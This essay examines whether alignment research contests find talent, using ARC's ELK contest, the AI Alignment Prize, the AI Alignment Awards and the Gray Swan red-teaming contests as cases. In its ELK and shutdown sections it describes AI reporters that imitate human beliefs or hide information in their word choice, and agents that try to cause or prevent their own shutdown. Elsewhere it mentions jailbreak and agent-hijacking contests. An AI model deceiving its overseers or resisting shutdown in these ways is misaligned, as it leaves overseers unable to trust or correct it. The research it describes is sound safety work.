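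Almost everyone at the Olympiad has prepared for it, but an alignment contest might compare someone who has read about the field for three years with someone who discovered it last month. Preparation affects scores even among very able people. In a randomised trial with 620 of the best young mathematicians in 44 countries, Agarwal and Gaule (2026) found that the offer of an 18-week course raised exam results by 0.16 standard deviations. They estimate that the gain was 0.66 standard deviations for students who kept going throughout. A judge who wants to assess ability should therefore ask entrants what they knew beforehand and how long they spent.

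The same trial suggests one way an alignment contest might be the better test. About half the students who were offered the course barely took part, and only 15% stayed fully engaged to the end. The researchers could explain only about a tenth of this variation from what they knew about the students at the start. Research takes persistence, and a short exam provides little evidence of it. Someone who has finished a month-long entry has at least shown that they can keep working on one hard problem for that long.

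### Acting on what the entries show

The Olympiad also shows that publishing a list of able people doesn't ensure that anyone uses it. Participants from low-income countries were about half as likely to take a doctorate at a leading department as participants from rich countries with the same score. Some may have preferred other careers, and Agarwal and Gaule cannot say how much of the gap this explains. They suggest fellowships for students from low-income countries and think leading departments should encourage them to apply.

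Alignment organisers, too, may have no vacancy or find that the best entrants don't want to move. An organiser can partly solve this by setting aside a salary or a grant before the contest opens. Anthropic's test worked at a company that already had jobs to fill. Hume wrote it in late 2023 because a public appeal had brought in more promising engineers than the company could interview. One early candidate scored far above everyone else, joined within weeks and soon found a way around a software bug that was blocking a launch. About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and dozens now work at the company. This is Anthropic's own account, and it doesn't include people the test wrongly turned away.

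### Designing a contest to find people

An organiser who is looking for people should not make too much of the difference between first place and tenth. In the example with 200 entrants, the winner's expected performance is 0.8 standard deviations above average, and the average for the top ten is about 0.6. The person in eleventh place has roughly a 40% chance of being a better researcher than the winner. This favours many small prizes over one large one, although the prize experiment in Mexico suggests that a single prize attracts more novel ideas. The organiser should therefore also write to people who narrowly missed a prize, which takes almost no effort.

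Judges should give credit for good reasoning that fails. Nobody knows how to solve the hardest alignment problems, so whether an entry succeeds depends heavily on luck. Judges can probably learn more about how an author will work next year from how clearly she states her assumptions and whether she finds the flaw in her own proposal than from whether her entry succeeds. Hume followed a similar principle. He avoided problems that hinge on a single insight, gave candidates many chances to show what they could do, and made the test so deep that even the strongest would not finish. The Olympiad data give some support to including hard parts, since points on the two hardest problems of each contest predicted later achievement somewhat better than points on the other four.

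Entries should normally come from individuals. If three people submit a joint proposal, the judges learn something about the group but can't tell who had the idea, so the organiser may hire the one who wrote it up. Teams could still enter if each member also submitted a separate part, or if the judges interviewed the members one by one.

Feedback matters because it allows a second attempt. Suppose two entries by the same person have scores that correlate at 0.4, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with her later performance. The average of the two then has a correlation of

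0.3 × 2 / √(2 + 2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.36,

and the expected performance of the best of 200 rises from 0.8 to about 1.0. The organiser also sees how entrants respond to criticism, which is a large part of research. The drawback is that detailed comments on 200 entries take a lot of expert time. An organiser could send short comments to everyone and invite only the best 30 to revise.

### Unpaid job tests

If 200 people each spend 20 hours on an entry, they do 4,000 hours of work in total, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Most of them receive no money for it. An employer who asked this of job applicants would deserve criticism, and the same criticism applies when the test is called a contest. This is also hardest on people with little free time.

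Job applicants tend to view work samples favourably, according to Roth and colleagues, and Hume reports that many candidates went past his four-hour limit because they were enjoying themselves. But people who enjoyed a test are more likely to say so than people who resented it and gave up. Contest entrants may also learn something, and unlike job applicants, they can publish what they wrote if the rules allow it.

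The objection is strongest when a contest is long and its organisers have not said that they are recruiting. They can address much of it by saying so, asking for only a few pages at first, and paying the people they invite to do more. Anthropic shortened its test to two hours, mostly because a four-hour one was hard to schedule. A shorter task gives judges less evidence, which is another reason for a paid second stage.

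### Entries written with AI

AI assistance is a more serious threat, because a judge may no longer be able to tell who did the thinking. Anthropic ran into this problem early, and Hume described it in January 2026. Candidates taking his test had to speed up a program running on a simulated chip. He let them use AI, as they would at work, and expected a four-hour problem to be too long for a model to complete alone.

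By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat nearly all of them within the time limit. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a new two-hour version from that point. The new version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour. Within two hours, Opus 4.5 had matched the best human result, which came from someone who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

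Some of Hume's colleagues proposed banning AI, but he disliked this because a ban would be hard to enforce and because people use AI in the job itself. Others proposed passing only candidates who did much better than Claude could alone. Hume feared that candidates, who need about half the time just to understand the problem, would do best by sitting back and watching Claude work. He settled on a set of puzzles in a tiny, strange programming language, unlike most of a model's training data. Early scores agreed well with the quality of candidates' previous work. He regretted losing the realism of the original test, and that loss also matters for predicting job performance, because work samples are used for this on the grounds that they resemble the job.

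Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* describes a similar experience at the company, which makes AI tools for researchers. An engineer there wrote a new take-home test, and Opus 4.5 solved it more or less on the first try.

Alignment contests are more exposed to the effects of AI use than either company's test, because entrants work at home for weeks and the judges don't see how. In the example with 200 entrants, if differences in how people use AI doubled the variance of the scores and were unrelated to research ability, the correlation would fall from 0.3 to 0.21 and the winner's expected performance from 0.8 to about 0.6. The drop would be larger if AI wrote most of every entry, because little in the entries would distinguish one author from another.

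If skill with AI is part of what makes a good researcher, which seems likely as more research involves directing AI systems, then a strong entry written with AI is still evidence about its author, as long as she added something. Organisers can find out roughly what AI contributes by giving their question to the leading models before the contest opens. They can then discount anything in an entry that the models produced unaided. Allowing more time may also help. When Hume published his original test as an open challenge with no time limit, the best human solution was still well ahead of Claude's, and he invited anyone who beat Claude's best score as of the launch of Opus 4.5 to send in their code and a résumé. That was in January 2026, and newer models may have closed the gap.

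Talking to the authors is a more direct check, because someone who did the thinking can usually say why she rejected the alternatives. A video call may not be enough. Some job candidates at Elicit have used AI to answer screening questions during the interview. Elicit also considers reviewing AI-written code an increasingly important skill, and says it is obvious when a candidate lacks it. Alignment contest organizers could run an equivalent test by meeting each finalist in person, giving her a plausible proposal with a serious flaw, and asking her what is wrong with it.

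## The 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit with two researchers, opened a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem it was researching. ARC wanted a solution and was also hiring, so the contest is a fair test of both views.

### The diamond in the vault

ARC explained ELK with a story about a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's doors, traps and other defences in ways too complicated for the owner to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed plan to forecast what the camera will show next. The owner picks plans whose forecasts show the diamond still on its pedestal.

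Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, so the forecast footage looks good even though the diamond is gone. A predictor that forecasts this footage correctly presumably contains the information that the picture is there. That information is the "latent knowledge" in the problem's name, and the owner wants access to it.

The natural approach is to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Training requires examples with correct answers, which people can supply only for thefts they can spot. Two very different reporters would fit these examples equally well. The one ARC calls the direct translator answers according to what the predictor has worked out, while the human simulator answers according to what a person watching the footage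 would believe. Both answer that the diamond is gone if the thief is clumsy, but only the direct translator does so if the picture is perfect, and the owner can't tell which of the two she has trained.

The same point can be put in symbols. Let z be the predictor's internal state, q a question, R(z, q) the reporter's answer and h the answer a person gives. Ordinary training looks for the reporter with the lowest

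average of ℓ(R(z, q), h),

where ℓ measures how far the reporter's answer is from the person's. Both reporters score zero on every example that people judged correctly. On examples that people got wrong, the human simulator does better, because it makes the same mistakes. Training therefore needs something extra that favours the direct translator, such as a penalty C(R) with a weight λ:

average of ℓ(R(z, q), h) + λC(R).

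The problem is to find a penalty C that is reliably larger for the human simulator. In its announcement, ARC told entrants that better data alone probably wouldn't solve ELK, and that the penalty would probably have to depend on the model's structure as well as its answers.

### Proposals and counterexamples

Entrants proposed training strategies, and ARC tried to break each one with a counterexample, a description of a possible world in which the strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. Suppose an entrant set the penalty C(R) to the size of the reporter, on the theory that telling the truth is simpler than imitating a person. ARC could reply that the predictor might represent the world so differently from us that translating its terms takes an enormous program, while imitating a person takes a fairly simple one. The penalty would then favour the reporter that imitates a person. When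 it announced the prizes, ARC listed nine features that the world in a counterexample could have, and an entry had to handle all of them at once or argue that some were impossible.

A counterexample only has to be possible, and ARC acknowledged that situations like these might never come up in practice. But the standard lets researchers judge many ideas quickly, because one conceivable failure is enough to reject an idea. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, liked it for that reason. He worried that alignment theorists have no natural way of learning whether an insight matters and can spend years on "fake progress".

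The most popular strategy relied on the idea that true information is useful. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, entrants proposed training another AI to do some task with the help of the reporter's answers, most often guessing the predictor's internal state, and rewarding the reporter when its answers helped. The simplest version fails because a reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words while the plain meaning of its answers stayed false. ARC thought a reporter could essentially always do this, so such entries earned only an honourable mention, worth $1,000. Better entries allowed only a small range of answers, or required the answers to many questions to be consistent with each other. To show how these could fail, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide information in facts that nothing else depends on, such as events on the dark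 side of the moon. ARC counted this as a substantive new assumption and gave these entries prizes. The entrants who won $5,000 or more had noticed the obvious flaw in the simplest version and addressed it.

Sam Marks proposed a strategy based on continuity. A thief might put a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera. The first attempt takes a second, the next half a second, and so on, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so a direct translator would answer almost identically about both, but a human simulator would switch abruptly from reporting a theft to reporting that all is well. A penalty on abrupt changes should therefore favour the direct translator.

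Applying this penalty requires a measure of how similar two situations are, and the obvious one is how close the predictor's internal states are. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence but reverses its meaning, so the penalty would fall on the direct translator, whose answers would jump. One could require the predictor to use a smoother representation, but ARC doubted that one always exists. ARC had not seen a version of the idea that avoided the problem, or found one itself.

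### What ARC wanted

ARC's announcement gave two reasons for the contest. ARC had explored only a small fraction of the possible training strategies, so it thought many people could potentially help solve ELK. It also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. Karnofsky, who was well placed to know, thought the contest was mostly a way to find researchers to hire. He added that ARC worried that good candidates would rule themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed.

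These purposes are compatible. An organisation that does an unusual kind of theory has to teach people what the work is before it can see who is good at it. When ARC announced its report on ELK in December 2021, in *ARC's first technical report*, it said it was hiring and would love readers to understand the research well enough to start doing it themselves.

ARC wrote in *ARC is hiring!* that it wanted to add one or two researchers in early 2022 to its staff of two, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. It most wanted applications from people excited about proposing the kinds of algorithms and counterexamples in the ELK report. It added that good candidates might already have their own ideas about the problem, "even if they don't work", and needed no research background.

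People could get these jobs without entering the contest, though. Applicants filled in a short form, then had a two-hour remote interview and a day at the office, with a longer trial where possible. ARC's contest rules did not promise winners an interview. The only additional people the contest could find were those who would not have filled in the form, or whom ARC would have turned down based on the form alone. Karnofsky's remark about candidates ruling themselves out suggests that ARC believed some people would not have filled in the form.

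### The prize rules

ARC offered $5,000 for any proposal that handled all the known counterexamples, even if ARC could break it with a new one. It offered $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered that either seemed promising enough or required a new idea to break. It offered amounts in between for promising ideas it had already considered, and for entries that supplied a new counterexample or otherwise clarified the problem.

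An organisation that wanted only ideas would have no reason to pay for ones it already had. The rule makes sense as a test of people, because an entrant who independently reaches an idea that ARC's researchers took seriously has shown that she can do the sort of thinking they do. Rediscovery may even be easier to judge than originality, because ARC had already thought about how good the idea was.

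The contest also treated multiple entries in a way that suits an organiser who is assessing people. Someone who submitted three proposals would get at least the prize that the best one deserved, but perhaps not much more, whereas an organiser buying ideas would want to pay for each good proposal.

Other rules mainly helped entrants learn. ARC invited "dumb questions" in the comments and promised to do its best to answer all of them. Entrants could email a rough outline and, if ARC had time, hear whether it was likely to qualify. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC might publish the idea with a counterexample, which later entries had to overcome. This saved people from repeating a known mistake and made the test harder for later entrants.

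The rules worked less well for comparing individuals who entered together. For instance, Jacob Hilton and Holly Mandel shared a $5,000 prize, which doesn't show an outsider who contributed what.

The $50,000 prize, which ARC never awarded, was the clearest sign that ARC also hoped to buy ideas, since it was worth ten times the basic prize and required novelty.

### Who won, and how much

ARC had received 30 distinct proposals from 25 people by the first cut-off, on 14 January. It announced $70,000 in prizes in *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Marks received $20,000. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Scott Viteri and an anonymous entrant known as P received $10,000 each, as did Hilton for a proposal of his own, and Maria Shakhova received $5,000. Karnofsky would have won $15,000, but his seat on the board made him ineligible. He also had a head start on most entrants because he had reviewed a draft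 of the ELK report.

About 85% of the proposals arrived after that first cut-off. By the close in mid-February, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, along with 24 honourable mentions. The awards totalled $274,000, about the middle of the annual salary range ARC was offering its researchers. The 32 prizes accounted for $250,000 of that, an average of roughly $7,800, so most winners received much closer to $5,000 than to $20,000.

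Roughly one proposal in six won a prize, but ARC wrote that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and that failing to win was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. One group of entries that was hard to judge, Hilton's among them, penalised the reporter for reading too much of the predictor's internal state. The hope was that truthful answers would depend on a few intermediate results, whereas imitating a person would require knowing what the camera showed. ARC objected that it sometimes takes less information to work out what a person will believe than to work out what is true. It had already raised an objection with the same structure to an idea in its own report, so it was unsure whether these entries deserved prizes. Most of them contained some further ingredient that settled whether they won.

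A prize in the ELK contest showed that the winner had understood a hard problem and made a competent attempt at it, but it is weak evidence that the winner was better than the people who narrowly missed a prize. This matters to anyone using the list of winners to choose whom to interview.

### Whether the contest found ideas

ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries and reported that several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples it had not seen before. It also wrote that, at a high level, most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much the entries would converge.

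Many of the entries used the same idea. ARC's results list 29 entries by name under six strategies, counting a joint entry once and Karnofsky, who appears under two strategies, twice. Sixteen of the 29 proposed making the reporter useful to another AI. One proposed continuity, and one proposed using the reporter to run "what if" experiments on the predictor. The 197 proposals ARC read therefore amounted to far fewer than 197 independent attempts, which is the problem with correlated entries described in the best-of-n calculation.

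Some of this probably resulted from how people prepared. Every serious entrant had to read the same long report, which already described many strategies and why they failed. Many entrants also talked to each other. One who later reviewed *ARC's first technical report* on LessWrong recalled people in Berkeley sharing their strategies over lunch and dinner, and going on weekend retreats devoted to ELK. The reviewer valued this shared culture but sympathized with the complaint that it had reduced independent thinking.

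The contest partly met the first of the four conditions for idea discovery, because some of what entrants submitted was new to ARC. But ARC did not say which tricks were new or how much they mattered, so outsiders can't judge them separately.

ARC published a counterexample to each of the main strategies, though it could also find counterexamples to its own ideas, and some of its counterexamples were speculative. One strategy was to compress the predictor's state before the reporter saw it, discarding whatever would help in guessing what a person would believe. ARC's counterexample was a compressor that itself imitated human judgement, but ARC was unsure whether any real system could do the required computation. It expected that in practice the best compressor would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. Such an approach might help with a real AI system even though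 it fails in the worst case, but the contest was not designed to reward partial success.

There is also little sign that ARC built on the entries. According to *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, by the summer of 2023 ARC had spent about a year mostly on a different approach to ELK, trying to formalise "heuristic arguments", a kind of reasoning about a neural network's behaviour that is less certain than proof but more systematic than intuition. ARC's account of this work does not mention the contest. An entry could have influenced the work without acknowledgement, but the approach doesn't closely resemble any of the six strategies.

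When LessWrong later featured some of ARC's further work on ELK, the writer of the accompanying note knew of no contest proposal that had been judged incredibly promising, or at least none that was also new. The writer guessed that the effort had taken hundreds of hours and perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars. This is one reader's impression, but it agrees with ARC's account and with the unawarded $50,000 prize.

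The ELK report did better than the contest. Another reviewer on LessWrong thought there was already plenty of follow-on work, though ELK was, as far as they knew, still unsolved. ARC had published the problem before it offered any prizes, so most of the credit for that work should go to the report. The contest did produce a public list of strategies and the reasons they fail, which may have kept later researchers from trying some of them again. This is a real but modest result for 197 proposals, and ARC's own staff did much of the work by supplying the counterexamples.

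### Whether ARC found a researcher

Hilton is the prizewinner most likely to have been hired because of the contest. By the summer of 2023 he had joined Christiano and Xu as a permanent member of ARC's theory team, which had grown from two permanent researchers to three since the start of 2022.

Hilton was not a newcomer, however. *Jacob Hilton*, a profile from the alignment research training programme MATS, lists his earlier work at OpenAI on scaling laws, interpretability and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He also has a doctorate in set theory. On 17 January 2022, three days after the contest's first cut-off, he published a long forum post on truthful language models as a "warm-up" for aligned AI. ARC could have found him by reading that forum, where it had advertised the contest.

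Christiano may not have needed even that. According to his website, he ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before founding ARC. Hilton also worked at OpenAI, on closely related subjects, so Christiano quite likely knew him, or at least his work, before the contest.

MATS also describes Hilton as ARC's executive director, but ARC's team page and Christiano's own website both give that title to Christiano, and the team page lists Hilton as a full-time researcher. Christiano also mentions a past job as technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute, so the most likely explanation is that Hilton led ARC while Christiano was in government and that MATS has not updated its profile. Either way, Hilton has become an important member of ARC. If the contest brought him there, it succeeded as a way of finding people.

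ARC did not say in its contest results or hiring posts that the contest led to a hire, so the link is unproven. ARC's one permanent addition had won a prize, which is some evidence for the link, but weaker than it seems, because ARC was advertising for people who enjoyed working on ELK and such people were likely to enter a contest on it anyway. Suppose half of the people ARC might have hired in this period would have entered and won a prize, whatever role the contest played in hiring. Then the chance that the new researcher would be a winner was 50% even if ARC ignored the results, and 100% if ARC hired only through the contest. Learning that the new researcher was a winner therefore only doubles the odds that the contest was responsible. Someone who began by thinking this 25% likely should move to 40%, then lower that estimate on learning that the winner was an alignment researcher from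 Christiano's former employer.

ARC's current team page lists five full-time researchers, and Hilton is the only one among the contest's named winners. ARC may have employed other winners in the past, since the page would not show someone who came for a few months and left, and in 2023 ARC also had a separate evaluations team.

ARC already knew several of the other people on its list, so the contest can't have brought them to its attention. When ARC published the ELK report, it thanked Carl Shulman, along with Karnofsky, for helpful discussions. When it announced the contest, it gave prizes for existing proposals to Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000), Yonadav Shavit ($1,000) and David Dalrymple ($5,000). Kumar and Maxwell also appeared in the final results.

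Marks, Krasheninnikov and Viteri would be better test cases if ARC had not heard of them before. A later job in alignment would still not be enough to show that the contest had discovered any of them. One would want to know whether an employer or funder had read the winning entry, and whether it affected the decision to hire or fund them.

ARC selected its next researchers without a contest. In 2023 applicants took a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, had a short phone call and spent a day at the office. Many would then come as visiting researchers for one to three months, and ARC expected to offer permanent jobs to about half of these visitors. In the post describing this process, ARC also wrote that some of its purely mathematical problems suited prizes better because they were self-contained and well posed. This suggests that ARC had come to see prizes as a way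 to get answers to precise questions and preferred tests and trial periods for choosing staff. It isn't an admission that the ELK contest had failed, because by then ARC was looking more for people with a strong theoretical background.

### What entrants got out of it

The contest probably did most for people whom ARC neither hired nor paid. The entrant who reviewed ARC's report had only recently moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, and the report was one of their first encounters with the field. They got most of the value from watching ARC propose a strategy, find the case that broke it and try again. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500. Many junior researchers used it to test for the first time whether they were suited to theoretical work.

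This is the training effect ARC said it wanted, although the evidence for its size is one participant's guess. But the same reviewer heard people ask whether ELK was the whole of the alignment problem and what would be left to do if ARC solved it, and thought the report should have explained more about how the problem fitted into a larger plan.

According to the review, the entrant also invited a friend from university to Berkeley to work on ELK together. She visited, got to know people in the field, moved to Berkeley to build her technical skills, and was a research resident at Anthropic by the time of the review. The reviewer's best guess was that the invitation had sped up her career considerably. ARC would have no reason to count her among the contest's results, and no one would find her through the published list of winners.

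## What became of ideas and winners in other alignment contests

Before he founded ARC, Paul Christiano funded the AI Alignment Prize, which Mowshowitz and Slepnev launched in November 2017 to encourage more and better work on alignment. No organisation backed the prize, so it had no jobs to offer and could discover talent only if someone else acted on the results.

### The AI Alignment Prize

The prize ran for four rounds.

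| Round | Entries | Winners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | Over 40 | Scott Garrabrant $5,000; Tobias Baumann, Vanessa Kosoy, John Maxwell, Alex Mennen and Caspar Oesterheld $2,000 each | $15,000 |
| January–March 2018 | 37 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter $5,000 jointly; Garrabrant $4,000; Stuart Armstrong $3,000; Kosoy $2,000; Alex Zhu $1,000 | $15,000 |
| April–June 2018 | From 12 people | Kosoy $7,500; Alexander Turner $2,500 | $10,000 |
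| July–December 2018 | 10 | Turner $7,500; Abram Demski and Garrabrant $7,500 jointly; Ryan Carey and Wei Dai $2,500 each | $20,000 |

The prizes from the four rounds add up to $60,000, although LessWrong gives the total as $50,000. More than half of the money went to Kosoy, Turner and Garrabrant. In the first two rounds, the organisers listed most winners' affiliations, and the three winners they called unaffiliated received $5,000 of the $30,000 awarded.

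Money was probably not the main attraction, because the number of entries fell by three quarters while the average payout per entry rose from about $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last. Part of the drop may come from how the organisers counted. For the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) reported the number of participants, some of whom may have sent several entries.

At least one winning idea quickly led to further work. *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) announced first prize for Garrabrant's taxonomy of the ways optimising for a proxy can fail. Within about three months, a reader had worked with him to formalise part of it and submitted the resulting paper to the second round. Garrabrant wrote in the comments that the post had sat in his drafts folder for months, about a fifth finished, and that he probably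 wouldn't have completed it without the prize.

The second round's top award was more controversial. Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave it to Everitt and Hutter for a paper on how AI systems that learn from rewards can become misaligned. One commenter saw no point in rewarding a 67-page paper that was already in progress when the round opened. Christiano replied that not paying for such work would save him some money, but would also push every winner to pretend that the prize had made a difference.

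### Why the prize ended

The organisers closed the prize in January 2019. They wrote that it had stimulated a lot of good work, but that participation had slowed from round to round and the prize wasn't worth continuing in its current form. The last round had run more than twice as long as the one before without attracting more entries. The organiser who proposed stopping later said that working on a project that wasn't growing was no fun. An organiser also said that the prize mainly took time, and money was not the obstacle.

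Readers disagreed about what had gone wrong. One thought the prize had rewarded work that would have happened anyway, without motivating additional work. This reader no longer thought it was worth entering after seeing who won the early rounds. Another replied that paying established researchers at first could be worthwhile if it changed what others expected. This second reader thought that very few people can do valuable alignment research, and that promising newcomers might need to see more than a year of dependable prizes before they made the effort to join them.

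Kosoy's account suggests that a prize can influence even an established researcher. She wrote that without the prize she would probably not have written the essay on her research agenda that won the third round, or would have written it much later. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, but the prize made an essay seem appropriate.

A reader who worked on the LessWrong website counted 16 awards (the announcements list 17) and saw none that had gone to somebody with a full-time project outside alignment. This reader had not entered because they expected a winning entry to take about a month. Turner replied that during the third round he had been doing coursework and research on computational molecule design, and had written his winning posts in his spare time.

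Turner guessed that entries fell because about 30 people who would not otherwise have attempted alignment research tried the prize early on, then lost heart when the winning entries looked more polished and productive than anything they could hope to write. He had felt this way himself in the second round. A commenter replied that a prize for the best work was a poor use of money because beginners need gradual rewards. The commenter argued that a flat subsidy for study and mentoring might do more to bring people into the field, which is a case for training people rather than finding them.

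Mowshowitz promised to write up his lessons from the prize. A reader who looked for the post months later could not find one.

### Alexander Turner as a newcomer

Turner is the best candidate for a newcomer discovered through the prize. His third-round posts were about "whitelisting", which limits an AI system to approved kinds of change so that it doesn't, for example, break a vase on the way to its goal. In the fourth round he won with a different approach, which penalises a system for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. He later developed this idea in his doctorate at Oregon State University. He then did a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley and became a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

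Much of this might have happened without the prize. Turner had developed whitelisting for an application to CHAI and extended it for a statistics course, so he was already trying to enter the field, and CHAI could see his work without a contest. His second post in the third round answered a criticism from Demski, so he was getting feedback on the forum anyway. He also wrote that he would probably have given up if the prize had been his only motivation.

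The prize could still have helped Turner. He had no research funding during the academic year and spent part of his time as a teaching assistant, so the $10,000 may have let him spend more time on research. Christiano's approval may also have impressed people who had not read the posts. But neither would count as talent discovery unless an employer or supervisor first read his work because it had won.

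Little is known about what the prize did for the unaffiliated winners. Maxwell, or somebody with the same name, won money in the ELK contest four years later, which suggests he remained interested in alignment but doesn't show that anyone hired or funded him.

### The AI Alignment Awards

The AI Alignment Awards asked for novel work on two problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system, like the program that runs past the coin, learns the wrong goal from training that looked fine. The other was the shutdown problem, designing a capable system that lets people turn it off. The contest received 118 submissions. In 2023 the organisers awarded seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totalling $61,000, and several honourable mentions of $1,000.

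Some of the prizes rewarded the author's understanding more than the proposal. Thane Ruthenis received $11,000 for a mathematical framework describing how a system comes to pursue something correlated with its intended goal. John Wentworth, one of the judges, did not find the proposal particularly promising, and noted that Ruthenis didn't either, but he praised Ruthenis's unusually strong grasp of the problem. Paul de Font-Reaulx won $5,000 for proposing to predict people's preferences from the way they value some things as means to others. Wentworth liked the idea, which was new to him, but thought the paper did little to develop it technically. Both entrants would have interested an organiser looking for researchers, even if one buying solutions might not have paid them.

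The top prize went to Elliott Thornley for work on the shutdown problem. He wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved that agents meeting certain fairly weak conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press, and that more useful agents will do so in more situations. To avoid this, a designer has to give up at least one of the conditions.

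Thornley proposed giving up completeness, the assumption that an agent always either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them. If one option is improved slightly, an exactly indifferent agent will choose it. Thornley's agent would instead have "preferential gaps", so it would still have no preference after a small improvement to one option. If it had such a gap between being shut down today and being shut down tomorrow, it would have no reason to accept even a small loss to change the date. He suggested training the agent by putting it in the same situation many times and rewarding it for choosing each option about equally often. He acknowledged that this training method was speculative.

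Thornley has since published more on the idea and, with colleagues, trained simple agents in small simulated worlds to behave in roughly this way. The idea has therefore outlasted the contest, though Thornley did much of the work himself. He was hardly a newcomer, since he was already a philosopher at Oxford and in 2023 held a fellowship for philosophers working on AI safety.

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a short proof that two attractive requirements conflict for an agent meant to be indifferent to being shut down. The first is that if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected value. The second is that the agent should prefer one action to another if it is better both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, whatever either action does to the chance of shutdown. Without the second requirement, an agent might sacrifice something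 to change that chance. The invented numbers below illustrate the conflict.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10 | 0 | 5.0 |
| B | 50% | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |

The first requirement makes the agent prefer A to B and C to D, and the second makes it prefer B to C and D to A. Its preferences are therefore circular, and whichever action it takes, it would rather have taken another. Nate Soares, who judged the entry, expected the result to be useful for analysing proposed solutions. A reader can check the argument in a few minutes, which is rare among alignment ideas, but it is unclear how many later researchers have used it.

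One winning entry was a paper by Ethan Perez and three colleagues on using language models to write tests for other language models. Researchers have widely used its 154 datasets. The contest contributed little to the paper, which came out of the team's research at Anthropic. Perez had advised the contest, so the organisers divided the $6,000 prize among his three co-authors.

Jan Betley, who may have had the most striking later career, received an honourable mention for an entry on corrigibility but did not win a main prize. Within two years he was first author of a paper on "emergent misalignment", the finding that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The contest may have had nothing to do with this, but an organiser who had interviewed only the seven winning teams would have missed him.

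### Contests that announced they were hiring

In September 2022, ALTER announced a contest, with a deadline more than a year away, for contributions to the research agenda in Kosoy's prize-winning essay. Kosoy ran the contest herself and said her "foremost reason" for the prize was hiring people to advance the agenda. She promised no mentoring, partly because she wanted to identify researchers who could work with little guidance.

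To win the $50,000, an entrant had to produce either a new theorem that was hard to prove or an unexpected new definition with an array of natural properties, and score at least 12 points out of 16 with the judges. One person commented that they were far from good enough to contribute. ALTER received only one submission, which fell short. It kept the prize money and found neither an idea nor a recruit through the contest.

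Kosoy's standard made sense for judging results, but it was probably too high for finding people. Anyone who could meet it without help was already almost a working researcher in the field, and less experienced people had no reason to submit partial work that might have shown promise. ARC attracted far more entries by answering beginners' questions and paying for ideas that failed.

OpenAI also wanted recruits from its 2023 Preparedness Challenge, which asked for unusual but plausible ways in which people could misuse its models. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* introduced the challenge as a way to identify less obvious dangers "(and build the team!)". The company promised to look for candidates for its new Preparedness team among the top contenders.

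OpenAI received hundreds of submissions, chose ten winners and named nine of them. Each won $25,000 in credits for using its models, which were worth much more to people who planned to continue that kind of work than to people who needed cash. The winning topics included financial crises, blackmail and interference with medical doses. About 70% of entrants stressed the models' potential to make malicious people more persuasive, so there were again far fewer separate ideas than entries. OpenAI said the exercise had helped it find new types of risk to test for, but did not say which.

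OpenAI did not report hiring any of the winners when it announced them. It may have hired one later without saying so, since companies rarely explain how they found an employee. It may also be harder to ask the team now. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), though OpenAI disputes this.

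### Interviews as prizes

More recent contests have often involved red-teaming, or attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has tied several to jobs. *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* (Dziemian, 2024) advertised $40,000 in bounties and promised winners priority consideration for jobs and internships at the company.

In 2025 Gray Swan and UK AISI ran a larger contest, with $171,800 in prizes. Thousands took part and 161 won money. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *Agent red teaming*, the ten people with the most successful attacks also won fast-tracked interviews at both organisations. Counting attacks makes the ranking hard to dispute, but it may favour persistence and free time over insight. The contest also offered $100 each to the first 50 new users to succeed, although someone new to the platform could be an experienced researcher. Neither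 organisation appears to have reported how many of the ten took an interview or got a job.

Contests like these can produce useful data even if no single entry is brilliant. According to NIST, American government researchers worked with Gray Swan, UK AISI and several AI companies to analyse more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants in one of Gray Swan's public contests. The participants had tried to hijack AI agents running on 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model.

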